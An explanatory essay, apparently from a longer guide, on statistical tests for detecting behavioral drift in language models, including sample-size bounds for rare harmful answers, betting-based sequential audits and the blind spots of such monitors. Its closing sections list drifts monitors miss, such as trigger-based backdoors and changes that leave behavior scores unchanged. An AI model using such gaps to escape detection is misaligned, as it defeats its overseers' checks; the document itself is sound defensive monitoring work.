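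A power curve is easier to interpret when it is plotted against the measured rate of a behavior rather than the number of training steps, because equal numbers of steps can produce different amounts of drift. In a small Qwen model, one step of ordinary fine-tuning moved the parameters about 3,000 times as far as one step of LoRA, a method that trains only small added matrices.

### Count the outputs needed to see a rare behavior

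If a behavior appears in a share p of outputs, the probability that n independent outputs contain no instance is (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep this below 5 percent, the developer needs

n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − p).

For p = 0.1 percent, n is 2,995, so the budget of 3,000 answers is just enough. For p = 0.01 percent, n is about 30,000. Medical researchers have long used the same calculation in reverse. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presents this rule as a reminder to surgeons who report complication rates of zero.

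A sample of 3,000 answers with no harmful ones is compatible with 0.1 percent of all answers being harmful, which would mean 1,000 harmful answers a day for a service that gives a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that even when test prompts are typical of real use, there may be orders of magnitude fewer of them than in deployment, so testing can miss failures that later occur.

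Ruling out a rate is also easier than showing an improvement. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how strongly a test with no harmful answers favors a harm rate of 0.05 percent over one of 0.1 percent. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a common safety benchmark, such a result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, which is almost no evidence for the lower rate. With 3,000 prompts, the same formula gives a ratio of 0.22.

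Importance sampling can reduce the number of outputs needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a copy of the model towards unsafe answers, samples from it, and reweights the samples to estimate how often the original would give unsafe answers. The method works only if the unsafe copy fails in the same ways as the original.

### Report the extremes as well as the mean

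In the earlier dosage example, a change of 10 nats on 1 prompt in 1,000 raised the mean by 0.01 nats. Suppose the developer also records the log-ratio of each of the 3,000 answers, and ordinary training has caused a drift of 0.5 nats, with a standard deviation of 1 nat between answers. The standard error of the mean is then 0.018 nats, which is larger than the 0.01-nat rise.

The highest log-ratio in the sample is far more informative. It would be about 4 nats without the harmful answers and is at least 10 with them. The 99th percentile, which is the 30th highest value, would barely change because only about three of the 3,000 answers are affected. Extremes need their own null distribution, since the largest of 3,000 noisy values is high even after harmless training.

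*Ventor-QTest* (2026), a method for checking models behind commercial interfaces, reports one statistic for average drift and another for the upper tail. These statistics sometimes ranked the same versions of a model differently. The researchers suggest that the upper tail may matter more for long tasks, where a single bad run can spoil the result.

Testing each topic separately can also show whether a quiet monitor is missing drift. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a mild loss of quality confined to one topic. A test that pooled all topics never detected the loss at any of three sampling rates. Separate tests for each topic detected it at all three, even with a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests.

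### Pair monitors and test the behavior directly

A second monitor helps most if it detects drifts that the first one misses. Reverse and forward KL complement each other in this way, as do two encoders trained on different tasks. Two monitors that miss the same drifts are hardly better than one, so the developer should test both on the same set of planted drifts.

A direct test for a known danger is often far more sensitive than a divergence estimate. In the worked example, MMD reliably detects an altered dose only once 28 percent of answers have changed. A checker that recognizes every wrong dose and raises no false flags would find at least one among 3,000 answers when wrong doses occur at a rate of 0.1 percent. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary answers, each sample contains about 30 false flags, and the smallest detectable increase rises to about 0.7 percent. The developer can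 lower that threshold by having people read the flagged answers.

Actively trying to provoke a failure can provide more evidence than a large passive sample. In Kaur's example, an attack works on 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If unsafe models cause harm on 0.1 percent of ordinary prompts and safe models on 0.05 percent, one failed attack provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a harmful response. An attack that works equally often on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

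The checker may itself drift, especially if it is a language model that another company updates. Li proposes keeping a fixed set of examples with human labels and regularly rescoring them with the current checker. Changes in the monitored product cannot affect these scores, so a shift suggests that the checker has changed. In tests on a silent version change, the method attributed the shift to the checker in all 60 runs. In tests with a stricter scoring prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs.

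### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A 5 percent false-alarm rate applies to one test. If the developer tests 20 checkpoints with fresh samples and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Repeatedly testing a growing sample inflates the rate less, because successive samples overlap, but the rate still rises with every test. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) describes the same problem in website experiments, where experimenters watch a dashboard and stop as soon as the result looks significant.

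Li measured the effect on a common industry procedure, which applies a 5 percent test to a rolling window each time a new observation arrives. The procedure raised an alarm on 75 percent of streams in which nothing changed. When there was a real change, 16 of the 60 detections it reported came before the change.

If the developer knows the number of checks in advance, a stricter threshold is enough to limit false alarms. For 20 checkpoints, a false-alarm rate of 0.25 percent per test keeps the overall rate below 5 percent. The smallest detectable ε rises from 0.75 to 0.9 percent for the template and from 28 to 34 percent for the subtle alteration. These increases are modest, but the method doesn't suit monitoring with no planned end.

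### Tests that remain valid at every look

A sequential test can be built as a betting game against the hypothesis that nothing has changed:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before seeing the next pair of answers, one from each model, choose a bet that neither gains nor loses on average if the models are identical.
3. Multiply the wealth by the result of the bet.
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth ever reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

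The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, a 1939 result that *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) reviews. If the models are identical, the average wealth remains 1 whatever the betting strategy. Wealth is never negative, so if a bettor who stops on reaching 20 had more than a 5 percent chance of getting there, the average wealth at stopping would exceed 1. The chance of reaching 20 is therefore at most 5 percent, even if the developer looks after every answer and can stop at any time.

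In the worked example, the developer could bet on flagged answers. The wealth is multiplied by 1.5 when the checker flags only the new model's answer and by 0.5 when it flags only the base model's. If the models are identical, the two cases are equally likely and the average factor is 1. Eight flags for the new model and none for the base model bring the wealth to 1.5⁸, or about 26 times its starting value, which is enough to raise an alarm. At a harm rate of 1 percent, this takes about 800 answers on average. At 0.1 percent it takes about 8,000, so the alarm would typically come during the third checkpoint's batch if the rate stayed the same. A test that restarted at each checkpoint would discard the earlier evidence. Larger stakes would need fewer flags but would lose more wealth whenever the checker flagged only the base model's answer.

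### Richter and colleagues' auditing test

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied this idea to model audits. Their test sends each prompt to the original and current models, and a scoring function gives each answer a behavior score, such as toxicity, between 0 and 1. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier batches, chooses the bet. If the two scores are b and b′, the wealth is multiplied by

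[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(τ),

where τ is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate. The test defines distance as the largest average gap that such a network can find between the two sets of scores. If this distance is at most τ, the average factor is at most (1 + τ)/exp(τ), which never exceeds 1. Small permitted changes thus cannot make the wealth grow on average.

The researchers planted drift by fine-tuning three open chat models, from the Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma families, on unsafe answers, and saved ten checkpoints of each. With the tolerance set to zero, a 5 percent false-alarm rate and up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80 percent of runs. It needed fewer samples, often only hundreds, to detect more distant checkpoints.

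To check for false alarms, they compared each original model with itself. In one comparison of 24 runs per model, the betting test gave false-alarm rates of 4.2, 0 and 0 percent, while a conventional Kolmogorov–Smirnov test repeated after every batch gave 8.3, 0 and 8.3 percent. The two tests differ by at most two runs per model. Even zero false alarms in 24 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 12 percent, so the proof supports the 5 percent limit better than this experiment does.

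The choice of tolerance can decide the outcome. Richter and colleagues set it at 0.0038, the distance caused by a change in Llama 3's sampling settings, and the test still detected all five versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. In a translation audit, they set it to the distance caused by adding examples to the prompt. The test distinguished the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 from a better translation model in nearly every run after 100 samples. With larger models, adding examples changed the translations much more, so the tolerance was higher and the test found no significant difference in up to 600 samples.

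### Monitors for a continuous stream

Richter and colleagues' test needs access to the original model throughout. A hospital that uses an AI system to draft clinical notes may have only a stream of new notes and a few old ones. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this case. The test compares each new item with a small calibration set from before any change and keeps learning which features to bet on.

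The test also starts a new game with one unit of wealth at every observation and adds up the wealth of all the games. If a change comes after a long quiet period, the new games don't carry the losses from that period. If nothing changes, the total grows by about one unit per observation on average, so it takes at least 1/α observations on average to reach a threshold of 1/α. This guarantee is weaker than Ville's, because false alarms will eventually occur. A developer who accepts one false alarm per 60,000 answers, or 20 batches of 3,000, has to set the threshold at 60,000 instead of 20. The guarantee is also only approximate with a finite calibration set, although 30 items were enough in the experiments.

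Zhou and colleagues planted shifts in restaurant reviews and bird photographs, and also used notes from before and after a known update to a clinical system. Their adaptive monitors generally detected the changes sooner than monitors with a fixed measure. In the reviews, the share that mentioned ambience rose from 52 to 88 percent. A fixed monitor that used a text description of ambience was still slow to detect this, so knowing the topic of a drift in advance does not guarantee a sensitive measure. A combination of two adaptive monitors was among the fastest in every setting. These changes were large, so the results give little evidence of how well the monitors would detect a behavior that appears in 1 percent of outputs.

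### Drifts that nobody planted

High power against planted drifts doesn't guarantee high power against an unforeseen one. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, for small parameter changes, the power of even the best test depends on the direction of the change, because some directions shift the output probabilities on the chosen prompts more than others, relative to the sampling noise. If a change doesn't shift those probabilities at all, no test on those prompts can detect it.

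Existing monitors are known to miss some kinds of drift. A monitor that checks only the first token misses a change in when the model ends its answers. Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed to find backdoors, which alter behavior only when a rare trigger appears in the prompt. The test also misses any change that leaves the behavior scores the same.

Developers can plant a wider range of drifts, replay past incidents, and ask people who did not build the monitor to devise new drifts. Each success supports a limited claim, such as that the monitor has an 80 percent chance of detecting a repeated template that appears in 0.75 percent of answers. Generalizing from these drifts to others is riskiest when the monitor's reading is part of the training reward.
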